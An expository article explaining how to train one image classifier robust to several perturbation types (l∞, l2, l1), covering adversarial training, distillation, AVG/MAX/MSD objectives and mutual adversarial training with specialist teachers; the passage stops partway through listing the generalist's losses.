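# Training one robust image classifier from several attack-specific teachers

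## Perturbation types, adversarial training and distillation

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and very small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make them return a wrong label. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep the right label under such changes. The main way to achieve it is adversarial training, which means training the network on pictures changed in this way. But a network trained against one kind of change usually stays vulnerable to others. One proposed remedy is to train a separate specialist network for each kind, then use the specialists' predictions to teach a single generalist network for deployment.

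The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. The definition has changed little since. Theoretical work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as an input that is very close to a natural one but gets a different, incorrect output.

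In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's prediction. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by ε × n × the average magnitude of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even though each value changes by only ε, and images have thousands of inputs. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

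### What an attacker may change

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation, written δ, is a list of 3,072 numbers to add to them. A perturbation type is a set of allowed perturbations, usually a ball, which contains every δ whose size is at most some radius. There are three common ways of measuring size.

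- The l∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- The l1 norm is the total amount of change, Σ |δᵢ|.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) sets the radii at 0.03 for l∞, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, and later work uses the same or nearly the same numbers. These three limits allow very different changes to the same photograph.

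| Change to the image | l∞ size (limit 0.03) | l2 size (limit 0.5) | l1 size (limit 12) | Allowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values move by 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92.2 | l∞ only |
| All 3,072 values move by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.499 | 27.6 | l∞ and l2 |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | l2 and l1 |
| Twelve values move by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | l1 only |

A change of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so the l∞ ball allows a faint change to every value. The l1 ball lets an attacker switch twelve values from fully off to fully on if the other 3,060 stay the same. The l2 ball is between these two extremes.

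None of the three balls contains another. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, point out that researchers choose the radii to ensure this, since otherwise robustness in the largest ball would be sufficient. So robustness to one type of perturbation may not carry over to another. Croce and Hein report that a ResNet-18 (a standard, fairly small image network) trained only against l∞ perturbations classified 48.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under l∞ attack and 59.8% under l2 attack, but only 7.7% under l1 attack.

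These balls only roughly approximate the set of changes a person would not notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly. A perturbation type also need not be a ball. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) also study small rotations and shifts of the whole picture in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

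### Adversarial training, one step at a time

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and S for the perturbation type. L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over images. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimisation the trainer looks for weights that keep the average loss low even under that change.

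For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly in reasonable time, so researchers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. For the l∞ ball, one step is

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size, and "clip" brings each entry of δ back between −ε and +ε. Take the settings that Maini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.03, a step of 0.003 and 40 steps, and follow a single colour value that starts at 0.500. If raising it would increase the loss, the first step takes it to 0.503. Ten such steps bring it to 0.530, the edge of the ball. An eleventh would take it to 0.533, and the clipping returns it to 0.530. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, in which case it starts back down. The other 3,071 values go through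 the same procedure at the same time.

The other two balls need different steps and projections. For l2, the attack moves along the gradient, rescaled to length α, and scales δ down if it is too long. With a radius of 0.5, for example, a perturbation of length 0.6 is multiplied by 0.5/0.6. For l1, the textbook step changes only the value with the steepest gradient, which is very slow. Maini and colleagues instead change several values at once, choosing how many at random between 5 and 20, and divide the step among them. Their l1 projection reduces the size of every change by the same amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero, so it tends to leave a few large changes.

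When PGD has finished, the trainer adds δ to the image and updates the weights on the result as if it were an ordinary training image. The justification is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Maini and colleagues note that the theorem does not strictly apply here, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but that the method works well in practice. Training this way takes a lot of computation, because the attack has to run again for each batch of images. Perturbations crafted against earlier weights may no longer fool the model. A 40-step attack adds about 40 gradient computations to each weight update.

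### Perturbation types and attack algorithms

The ball defines which perturbations the attacker may use, and PGD is only one algorithm for searching it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Both algorithms can search the same l∞ ball, and Mądry and colleagues treat them as attempts at the same inner maximisation, though PGD is much more thorough.

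Testing a network with only one attack can make it look far more robust than it is. Maini and colleagues' l∞-trained CIFAR-10 model scored 57.4% under FGSM and 50.3% under their own PGD attack at the same radius. The gap was much larger for their l1-trained model, which scored 69.1% against the l1 PGD attack used in its training but 7.9% when they counted every attack they ran within the same l1 ball. Most of that drop came from attacks other than the training attack, including one that does not use gradients. They attributed similar failures on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to masked gradients, where the gradient no longer points towards harmful changes that still exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a stronger attack could lower it.

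The phrase "attack-specific teacher" can mean two things. Some researchers train one teacher per perturbation ball, so the teachers resist different sets of changes. Others train one teacher per attack algorithm, such as one on FGSM and one on PGD. These teachers may differ only in how well the attacker searched a single set during training, so success in combining them is weak evidence about combining teachers trained on different balls.

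### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed distillation to compress a large network, or the averaged predictions of several, into one small network. The student network trains to reproduce the teacher's outputs, with or without the correct labels. In their first test, on MNIST, a small network made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the outputs of a larger network, which itself made 67.

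A dataset label gives only the correct class, such as "cat", but a teacher gives the student a probability for every class. This distribution is called a soft label, and the ratios between the probabilities of the wrong classes carry information about which classes resemble each other. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good network will hardly ever label a photograph of a BMW as a garbage truck, but it gives "garbage truck" a far higher probability than "carrot".

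The trouble is that a confident teacher squeezes those ratios into very small numbers, and temperature is the remedy. A network first computes a score zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives a three-class example in which the teacher assigns a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.95 for cat, 0.04 for dog and 0.01 for truck. At T = 3, the same scores give 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The order is unchanged, but the gap between dog and truck is now large enough to affect training.

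To measure how far a student is from its teacher, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the teacher's distribution and q for the student's, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

and it equals zero only when the two agree on every class. Suppose a student, also at T = 3, returns 0.64 for cat, 0.14 for dog and 0.22 for truck. A loss computed from the correct class alone cannot separate this student from the teacher, because both give cat 0.64. The KL divergence can: it comes to 0.22 · ln(0.22/0.14) + 0.14 · ln(0.14/0.22), or about 0.036, and training pushes it down by moving probability from truck back to dog. Dividing the logits by T also shrinks the gradients, by a factor of roughly T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-label loss by T² when they combine it with a loss on the true label.

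Distillation alone does not make a network robust. An early defence called defensive distillation used no adversarial training for either network, and Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried. Later methods use adversarial examples during distillation. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019), a robust teacher receives the clean image and the student receives a version perturbed to raise the student's own loss. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two outputs, so the student learns to match the teacher's clean-image output when its own input is perturbed.

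Goldblum and colleagues use offline distillation, in which the teacher finishes training first and then stays fixed. In online distillation, the networks train at the same time, each learning from soft labels that change as the others improve. Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021) use online distillation in *Mutual Adversarial Training* and argue that a fixed teacher limits how much its student can improve. A practical advantage of offline distillation is that one robust teacher, which takes a lot of compute to train, can be reused for any number of students.

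### Three ways to count correct answers

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Average robust accuracy is the mean of its accuracies under each perturbation type. Union accuracy, which some papers call worst-case accuracy, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack considered. Tramèr and Boneh consider union accuracy the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker can choose whichever perturbation type works on a given image.

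Union accuracy can vary widely for the same average accuracy. If a classifier labels ten clean images correctly and three attacks each defeat four of them, its accuracy against each attack is 60%, and so is the average. Union accuracy is also 60% if all three attacks defeat the same four images. It falls to 20% if the first attack defeats images 1 to 4, the second 3 to 6 and the third 5 to 8, because only images 9 and 10 survive all three. It falls to 0% if the first defeats images 1 to 4, the second 5 to 8, and the third 9, 10, 1 and 2, because no image survives all three. The separate accuracies guarantee only that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of them.

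Croce and Hein's l∞-trained network had an average robust accuracy of 38.5% but a union accuracy of 7.7%, the same as its accuracy under l1 attack alone. So, up to rounding, every image it classified correctly under the l1 attack was also classified correctly under the l∞ and l2 attacks, and its good results on those two did not raise its union accuracy.

Keeping several specialists and pooling their votes does not reliably close this gap. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation type, may be robust to neither. This is plausible because an attacker only needs to push one member hard enough to change the joint prediction. The remaining questions are how to transfer what the specialists have learned into one network and which attacks that network should train on. It can train on all of them and average the losses (AVG), or train only on the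 attack that currently does the most harm for each image (MAX).

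## Average and worst-case training without teachers

The simplest way to make one network resist several perturbation types uses no teachers. The trainer attacks each image once with each type and updates the network on the results. Tramèr and Boneh described two versions of this method in 2019, AVG and MAX, and later researchers have mostly refined one or the other.

### The two objectives

Suppose there are M perturbation types, S₁ to S_M. Let Lₖ be the loss on an image after the most harmful change that the attack finds within Sₖ. The two objectives are

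AVG: min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ (1/M) Σₖ Lₖ ]

MAX: min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ maxₖ Lₖ ]

AVG training corresponds to average robust accuracy, and MAX training to union accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh derived both methods by replacing the error count in each metric with a loss that a network can learn from.

AVG and MAX update the weights with different gradients. Let gₖ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, computed on the image after the attack for type k has changed it. AVG uses the mean, (g₁ + … + g_M)/M. MAX uses only the gradient from the attack that reached the highest loss on that image. Danskin's theorem justifies this in the same way it justifies ordinary adversarial training.

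For example, an image might have a loss of 1.2 under the l∞ attack, 0.6 under the l2 attack and 2.1 under the l1 attack. If the loss is cross-entropy (minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability), the network assigns the correct label probabilities of 30%, 55% and 12% under the three attacks. AVG trains on the mean loss, 1.3, with the gradient (g∞ + g₂ + g₁)/3, where each g is the gradient of the loss under one attack. MAX trains on the largest loss, 2.1, with the gradient g₁. The l1 gradient therefore has three times as much weight under MAX as under AVG, and the other two gradients have zero weight under MAX.

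The three attacks also influence AVG's update unequally. Cross-entropy pushes up the correct class's logit in proportion to one minus that class's probability, which here is 0.70, 0.45 and 0.88, so the l1 attack already has the most influence. The bigger difference between AVG and MAX is that MAX can switch abruptly from one attack's gradient to another's. If one update lowers the l1 loss to 1.1 and leaves the other two unchanged, MAX will use only the l∞ gradient the next time it trains on this image.

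MAX and AVG need the same number of attack steps, because MAX also has to run every attack to find the worst one. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, the l∞ attack took 10 steps and the l1 attack 20, so both objectives needed 30 steps per image. MAX then trains on only the worst perturbed image, while AVG trains on all of them, so MAX saves only the extra weight gradients and some memory (AVG overflowed the GPU until Tramèr and Boneh halved the batch size). The computation for both grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

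### How far apart the objectives can be

For M losses that are never negative,

mean ≤ maximum ≤ M × mean

The maximum loss is at least the mean and at most the sum of the losses, which is M times the mean. In the example, 2.1 lies between 1.3 and 3.9. The same bounds hold after averaging over images, so driving either objective to zero also drives the other to zero. The bounds also limit the harm of minimizing AVG when MAX is the goal, because a network with the lowest possible AVG loss has a MAX loss at most M times the lowest possible MAX loss.

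This guarantee is weak when the losses are not close to zero, and the two objectives can then favour different networks. If network A has losses of 1.2, 0.6 and 2.1 under three attacks, and network B has a loss of 1.5 under each, A is better by AVG (1.3 against 1.5) but B is better by MAX (1.5 against 2.1). The same inequality applies to error rates. With three attacks, an average error of 10% means a union error of at most 30%, but an average error of 40%, which is closer to CIFAR-10 results, gives a useless limit of 120%. The inequality also covers only the losses that the attacks found.

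### A case where no classifier can resist both attacks

Neither objective can succeed if no classifier can resist all the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this can happen, using an artificial two-class problem from work by Tsipras and colleagues.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ (at least one half) and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, for instance, η is 0.02. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of +200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

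An l∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04. Shifting all the weak features against the label moves the mean of their sum from +200 to −200, so the sum has the wrong sign about 98% of the time. The strong feature barely changes. An l1 attacker can change the features by a total of 2. This shifts the sum of the weak features by at most 2, but it is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that resists the l∞ attack therefore has to rely on the strong feature, and one that resists the l1 attack has to rely on the weak ones.

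The proof shows that no clever combination of the features gets around this. After the l∞ attack, an input labelled +1 has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. After the l1 attack, an input labelled −1 has exactly the same mixture. The two inputs come from the same distribution and have opposite labels, so whatever a classifier gains on one it loses on the other. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on this mixture, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse mixture. Its accuracies are then

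under l∞: ½(1 + a − b)  under l1: ½(1 + b − a)

These always add up to 1, so average robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%, which a classifier could reach by always giving the same answer. Union accuracy cannot exceed 50% either. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts, where the limit approaches 50% as the number of positions the attacker can move the strong feature to increases.

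Where the theorem applies, it covers every classifier, so no training method could help, with or without teachers. But it depends on budgets just large enough to reverse one whole group of features. Tramèr and Boneh also describe other settings of the same problem in which a non-linear classifier can resist both l∞ and l1 attacks. The theorem also assumes data with one strong feature and thousands of independent weak ones. Photographs do not have this structure, and Tramèr and Boneh only hypothesize that networks learn superficial patterns with similar properties. The theorem therefore makes a conflict between perturbation types plausible for real images but does not establish its size.

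### What Tramèr and Boneh measured

Tramèr and Boneh trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with radii of 0.3 for l∞, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1. On CIFAR-10 they trained a larger network, a wide ResNet, against l∞ and l1 only, with radii of 4/255 (about 0.016) and 2000/255 (about 7.8). These radii are well below the 0.03 and 12 used in later work, so the CIFAR-10 scores are not comparable with later ones.

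| Dataset | Training | Clean | l∞ | l1 | l2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST | l1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | l2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | AVG | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| MNIST | MAX | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
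| CIFAR-10 | l1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | AVG | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | – | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

Training with either objective gave higher union accuracy than any specialist. On CIFAR-10, it lost almost no clean accuracy relative to the specialists, though a network with no adversarial training reached 95.7%.

A tougher comparison is with a hypothetical network that matches each specialist on its own perturbation type. On CIFAR-10, such a network could have a union accuracy of up to 66.2% and an average robust accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 61.1% and 64.1% for MAX. On MNIST, its union accuracy could be up to 71.8%, compared with 52.4% for MAX. Methods that learn from specialists are meant to close this gap.

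Tramèr and Boneh also trained on l∞ perturbations together with rotations and shifts. Union accuracy on MNIST was 83.8% for MAX and 82.9% for AVG, and on CIFAR-10 it was 65.7% for MAX and 65.2% for AVG. MAX had higher union accuracy than AVG in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Each score comes from 1,000 test images and has a margin of roughly three points either way, so I would put more weight on the consistent direction than on any one gap. MAX's lead was less consistent on average robust accuracy, where AVG was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 with rotations, at 73.0% to 72.4%.

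Both CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so they had enough capacity to fit it, but they failed on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may memorize more because they cannot find features that resist both attacks.

The MNIST results have a more specific cause. The l∞-trained network learned first-layer filters that respond only to values above 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an l∞ attacker limited to changes of 0.3 cannot activate the filters from those pixels. An l1 or l2 attacker can activate them by making larger changes, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD cannot use it to find those changes. The network scored 66.9% against a gradient-based l1 attack and 15.0% against the Pointwise Attack, which does not use gradients.

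The AVG and MAX networks learned the same kind of filter. This is a particular problem for MAX because it chooses between attacks by their measured losses. If hidden gradients keep the l1 attack's measured loss low, MAX will train on another perturbation even when a much more damaging l1 perturbation exists.

Training on the worst of several attack types also does not make a network equally robust to mixtures of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with a smaller l∞ change, the accuracy of the MAX network on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. A mixture of l∞ and l1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

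### Multi steepest descent

In both AVG and MAX, each attack searches its own ball from start to finish and ignores the others. Maini and colleagues replaced the separate attacks with a single one, multi steepest descent (MSD), which reconsiders the perturbation type at every step:

1. Start with no perturbation, δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
3. Make three candidates from the current δ. For each norm, add the step that suits that norm and project the result onto that norm's ball.
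4. Run the network on all three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.
5. Go back to step 2 until the set number of steps is complete, then train the network on x + δ.

If the first three candidates have losses of 0.9 for l∞, 0.7 for l2 and 1.1 for l1, MSD keeps the l1 candidate and builds the next three from it. If those have losses of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.3, it switches to l∞. Switching type can undo earlier changes. For example, an increase of 0.5 in a colour value under l1 shrinks to 0.03 when the l∞ projection clips it. MSD chooses the l∞ candidate only if its loss is the highest after clipping. The final δ always lies inside the ball of the last type chosen, so MSD never trains on a change that exceeds all three limits.

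The three candidates can share one gradient. Over 40 steps, MSD needs 40 gradient computations and 120 runs of the network without gradients, which take less compute. Three separate 40-step attacks need 120 gradient computations.

On MNIST, with the same three radii as Tramèr and Boneh, the MSD network had a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for Maini and colleagues' own MAX network and 34.9% for their AVG network. MSD's accuracy also varied less across attack types. It was 62.7% under l∞, 67.9% under l2 and 65.0% under l1, while AVG's was 65.2%, 60.1% and 39.2%. Clean accuracy was 98.3% for MSD, 98.6% for MAX and 99.1% for AVG.

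The 16-point lead over MAX probably overstates the advantage. Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% for MAX and 49.9% for AVG at these radii with the same network design. The two teams used different test attacks, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But Tramèr and Boneh also trained differently, using a weaker attack in the first epoch (one pass through the training set), and Maini and colleagues suspect this helped balance the perturbation types.

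Maini and colleagues' stronger evidence is that MSD was more reliable when they tried many training settings for each method. MAX exceeded 40% union accuracy in only 10% of its runs, and AVG was even more sensitive to the settings. MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of its runs. Nearly all the networks exceeded 50% when the test used only gradient-based attacks, so most of the failures came from the hidden gradients described above. The MSD network had fewer of the threshold filters that hide gradients.

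MAX lost its lead over AVG on CIFAR-10, where Maini and colleagues measured union accuracies of 34.9% for MAX, 40.6% for AVG and 47.0% for MSD. This is odd because MAX directly targets union accuracy.

### Why MAX can train badly

Gradient-based training works best when a small change in the weights produces only a small change in the gradient. Adversarial training often fails to meet this condition, because after a small update the attack may find a quite different perturbation, which makes the gradient jump. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, derived upper bounds on this jump. For a single perturbation type the bound is 2Cₖεₖ, where εₖ is the radius and Cₖ measures how strongly the weight gradient depends on the input. For AVG the bound is the mean of the separate bounds, and for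 MAX it is the largest of them, so separate bounds of 1, 2 and 6 would give 3 for AVG and 6 for MAX.

These are upper limits, so they show that MAX can be less stable, not that it always will be. Xiao and colleagues also derived bounds on how well the trained network does on new data, but only for AVG and only if the loss is convex in the weights (roughly bowl-shaped), which the loss of a deep network is not. One bound limits the gap between training and test loss to 2L²Tα/n, where L is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, T is the number of updates, α is the step size and n is the number of training images. The step size therefore matters, and a single step size may suit some perturbation types much better than others.

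Their method, which they call ADT, gives each type its own step size. In theory this should be small where the gradient changes quickly. Nobody can measure that directly for a deep network, so ADT estimates it from the current loss:

αₖ = α · (L₁ + … + L_M) / (M · Lₖ)

If the l∞, l2 and l1 losses over a whole batch were 1.2, 0.6 and 2.1, ADT would multiply their gradients by 1.08, 2.17 and 0.62 before averaging. AVG would multiply each by 1, and MAX would multiply them by 0, 0 and 3 if l1 were the worst attack for every image. ADT therefore gives the most weight to the attack with the lowest loss, the opposite of MAX. Dividing a loss's gradient by the loss gives the gradient of its logarithm, so a 10% reduction in loss counts equally under ADT whichever attack it comes from.

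Xiao and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and the usual radii. They ran each method five times, and the ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Training | Clean | Average robust | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 85.28% | 56.91 ± 0.34% | 43.28 ± 0.55% |
| MAX | 84.96% | 54.77 ± 0.22% | 46.08 ± 0.43% |
| MSD | 83.51% | 57.49 ± 0.11% | 46.99 ± 0.23% |
| ADT | 85.87% | 59.16 ± 0.09% | 46.05 ± 0.31% |

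ADT had the highest average accuracy and roughly matched MAX on union accuracy. MAX's union accuracy was 2.8 points higher than AVG's, whereas it was 5.7 points lower in Maini and colleagues' experiment, which used the same kind of network and the same radii.

Weight averaging may explain part of the reversal. Xiao and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose and fell sharply from one epoch to the next under all the methods they plotted, including AVG. Keeping a running average of the weights smoothed out these swings and raised accuracy by 2.67 points for MAX and 1.56 for AVG. The 1.11-point difference between these gains is too small to account for the whole reversal.

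The tests also differed. Xiao and colleagues used gradient-based attacks, and their l1-trained specialist scored 89.8% under l1 attack. Maini and colleagues' l1 specialist scored 7.9% under a wider range of attacks, so the newer l1 scores may well be too high. The results also contain at least one error. The l∞ specialist has a union accuracy of 40.11% but an l1 accuracy of 17.19%, and union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any single attack. I would not conclude from either experiment that MAX or AVG is generally better on CIFAR-10.

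### Training on one attack at a time

All the AVG and MAX variants above need more computation as the list of attacks grows. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), proposed by Madaan, Shin and Hwang, avoids this by picking one perturbation type at random for each update. With three equally likely types, the expected gradient is (g∞ + g₂ + g₁)/3, the same gradient that AVG computes in full, but the sampling adds randomness. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, SAT had a union accuracy of 43.12%, almost the same as AVG, but the spread between runs was 1.89 points, compared with 0.55 for AVG.

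Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, argue that purely random choice can go wrong when the same attack comes up several times in a row. Each update helps against the chosen attack but may move the weights away from a region that resists the others. They estimate how far the weights can safely move:

‖Δθ‖ < 2 · ‖∇R‖ · cos ψ / λ

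R is the average robust loss, ψ is the angle between its gradient and the gradient for the chosen attack, and λ is the sharpest curvature of R at the current weights. When the two gradients point the same way, cos ψ is 1. At 60 degrees, cos ψ falls to 0.5, which halves the safe distance. At 90 degrees or more, the formula gives no safe distance.

The argument plausibly extends to MAX, though Wang and colleagues did not test it. If the same attack is the worst on most images for many batches, MAX comes close to training on that attack alone.

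Their own method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may turn out better. In CAS, each attack is a machine, and its payout, or reward, has two parts.

- The reward for direct progress is the rate at which the logarithm of the attack's own loss has been falling over its most recent uses.
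- The reward for side effects depends on the losses under the other attacks. Suppose the loss under a fog attack falls from 1.0 to 0.8 between two uses, and 40% of the updates in between used l∞. The l∞ attack then gets a credit of 0.4 × ln(1.0/0.8), or about 0.09, times a weight for the importance of fog. If the loss had risen, the credit would be negative.

CAS adds the two parts to get a total reward R and gives each attack a score of

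exp(10 · R) + √(2 ln N / Nₖ)

where N is the total number of updates and Nₖ is the number that used attack k. After 1,000 updates, the second term is about 1.18 for an attack used 10 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times, so neglected attacks get another chance. CAS then picks an attack at random, with probability proportional to its score times its importance weight. The update combines the loss on the attacked image, with a weight of 8/9, and the loss on the clean image, with a weight of 1/9.

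Wang and colleagues took networks already robust to one perturbation type and trained them for 10 more epochs against 21 attacks. Three were the l∞, l2 and l1 attacks, and the other 18 included fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. Their CIFAR-10 average gives half the weight to the three norm-based attacks and half to the rest.

| Training | Clean | Weighted average robust | Three norms only | Time, averaged over three datasets |
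|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.56% | 51.46 ± 0.23% | 53.47% | 47,241 s |
| SAT | 84.62% | 51.41 ± 0.40% | 53.81% | 2,387 s |
| CAS | 85.26% | 51.79 ± 0.35% | 52.91% | 2,408 s |

AVG took about 20 times as long as CAS because it ran all 21 attacks for every update. CAS was only 0.38 points ahead of SAT on the weighted average, about the size of the variation between runs, and it was behind SAT on the three norm-based attacks. PCGrad, a method that computes every attack's gradient and removes the parts that conflict, scored 52.07%, slightly better than CAS, but was as slow as AVG. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, CAS had a clearer lead, with 57.76% against 56.33% for AVG and 55.91% for SAT.

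The main results suggest that running one attack per training update, instead of all of them, lowers average robustness little or not at all. They do not include union accuracies.

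## Mutual adversarial training: how the specialists teach the generalist

AVG, MAX and MSD each train a single network from the true labels. In 2021, Liu and colleagues introduced mutual adversarial training (MAT), a form of online distillation. MAT adds a specialist for each perturbation type and trains the specialists and the generalist together, so that the generalist also learns from the specialists' soft labels.

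### The two-network version

MAT adapts an earlier method for unattacked images. In *Deep Mutual Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) trained two networks together, each on the true labels and on the other's predictions.

According to Zhang and colleagues, two untrained networks can teach each other because they start from different weights. The true labels soon lead both to the right class on the training images, but the networks still assign different probabilities to the next most likely classes. Each network therefore gets a second estimate of which wrong classes are plausible, while the true labels keep the pair from drifting into shared mistakes. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, a small network reached 68.99% clean accuracy when trained alone, 69.48% with a larger, fixed teacher, and 70.73% when the larger network trained alongside it.

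MAT applies the same idea to attacked images. Call the networks h₁ and h₂, and let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities they give for the clean image x. Let u₁ be the image after an attack on h₁. The loss for h₁ is

L₁ = (1 − w) · C(p₁(u₁), y) + w · KL(p₂(x) ‖ p₁(u₁))

where y is the correct label, C is a classification loss, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the other network's soft label counts. So h₁ has to classify its own attacked image correctly, and also give it roughly the probabilities that h₂ gives the clean image. The loss for h₂ is the same with the two networks swapped, and training minimises the sum.

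For C, Liu and colleagues use the boosted cross-entropy that Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, introduced:

C(p, y) = −ln pᵧ − ln(1 − r)

Here pᵧ is the probability of the correct class and r is the highest probability of any wrong class. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second, the margin term, grows when a wrong class has a high probability.

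For example, if a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, ordinary cross-entropy is 0.69 no matter how the network divides the rest. If one wrong class gets 0.4, the margin term adds 0.51, for a total of 1.20. If the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 share the remaining 0.5 equally, the margin term adds 0.06, for a total of 0.75.

### From two networks to M + 1

For M perturbation types, MAT trains M specialists, h₁ to h_M, and one generalist, h₀. Specialist m trains only on attacks of type m. If uₘ is the image after attack m on specialist m, its loss is

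Lₘ = (1 − w) · C(pₘ(uₘ), y) + (w/M) · Σₙ KL(pₙ(x) ‖ pₘ(uₘ))

where the sum runs over the specialist's peers, n ≠ m.

The generalist has to face every attack. Let vₘ be the image after attack m on the generalist, and let Gₘ be the generalist's combined loss on it:

Gₘ = (1 − w) · C(p₀(vₘ), y) + w · KL(pₘ(x) ‖ p₀(vₘ))

Each attack is therefore paired with the specialist for that attack. The l1 specialist supplies the soft label when the generalist faces an l1 attack, and likewise for the others. Liu and colleagues propose three losses for the generalist:

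- **MAT-AVG** uses the mean over all attacks, L₀ = (G₁ + … + G_M)/M.
- **MAT-MAX** uses L₀ = Gₖ, where k is the attack with the highest classification loss C(p₀(vₘ), y).
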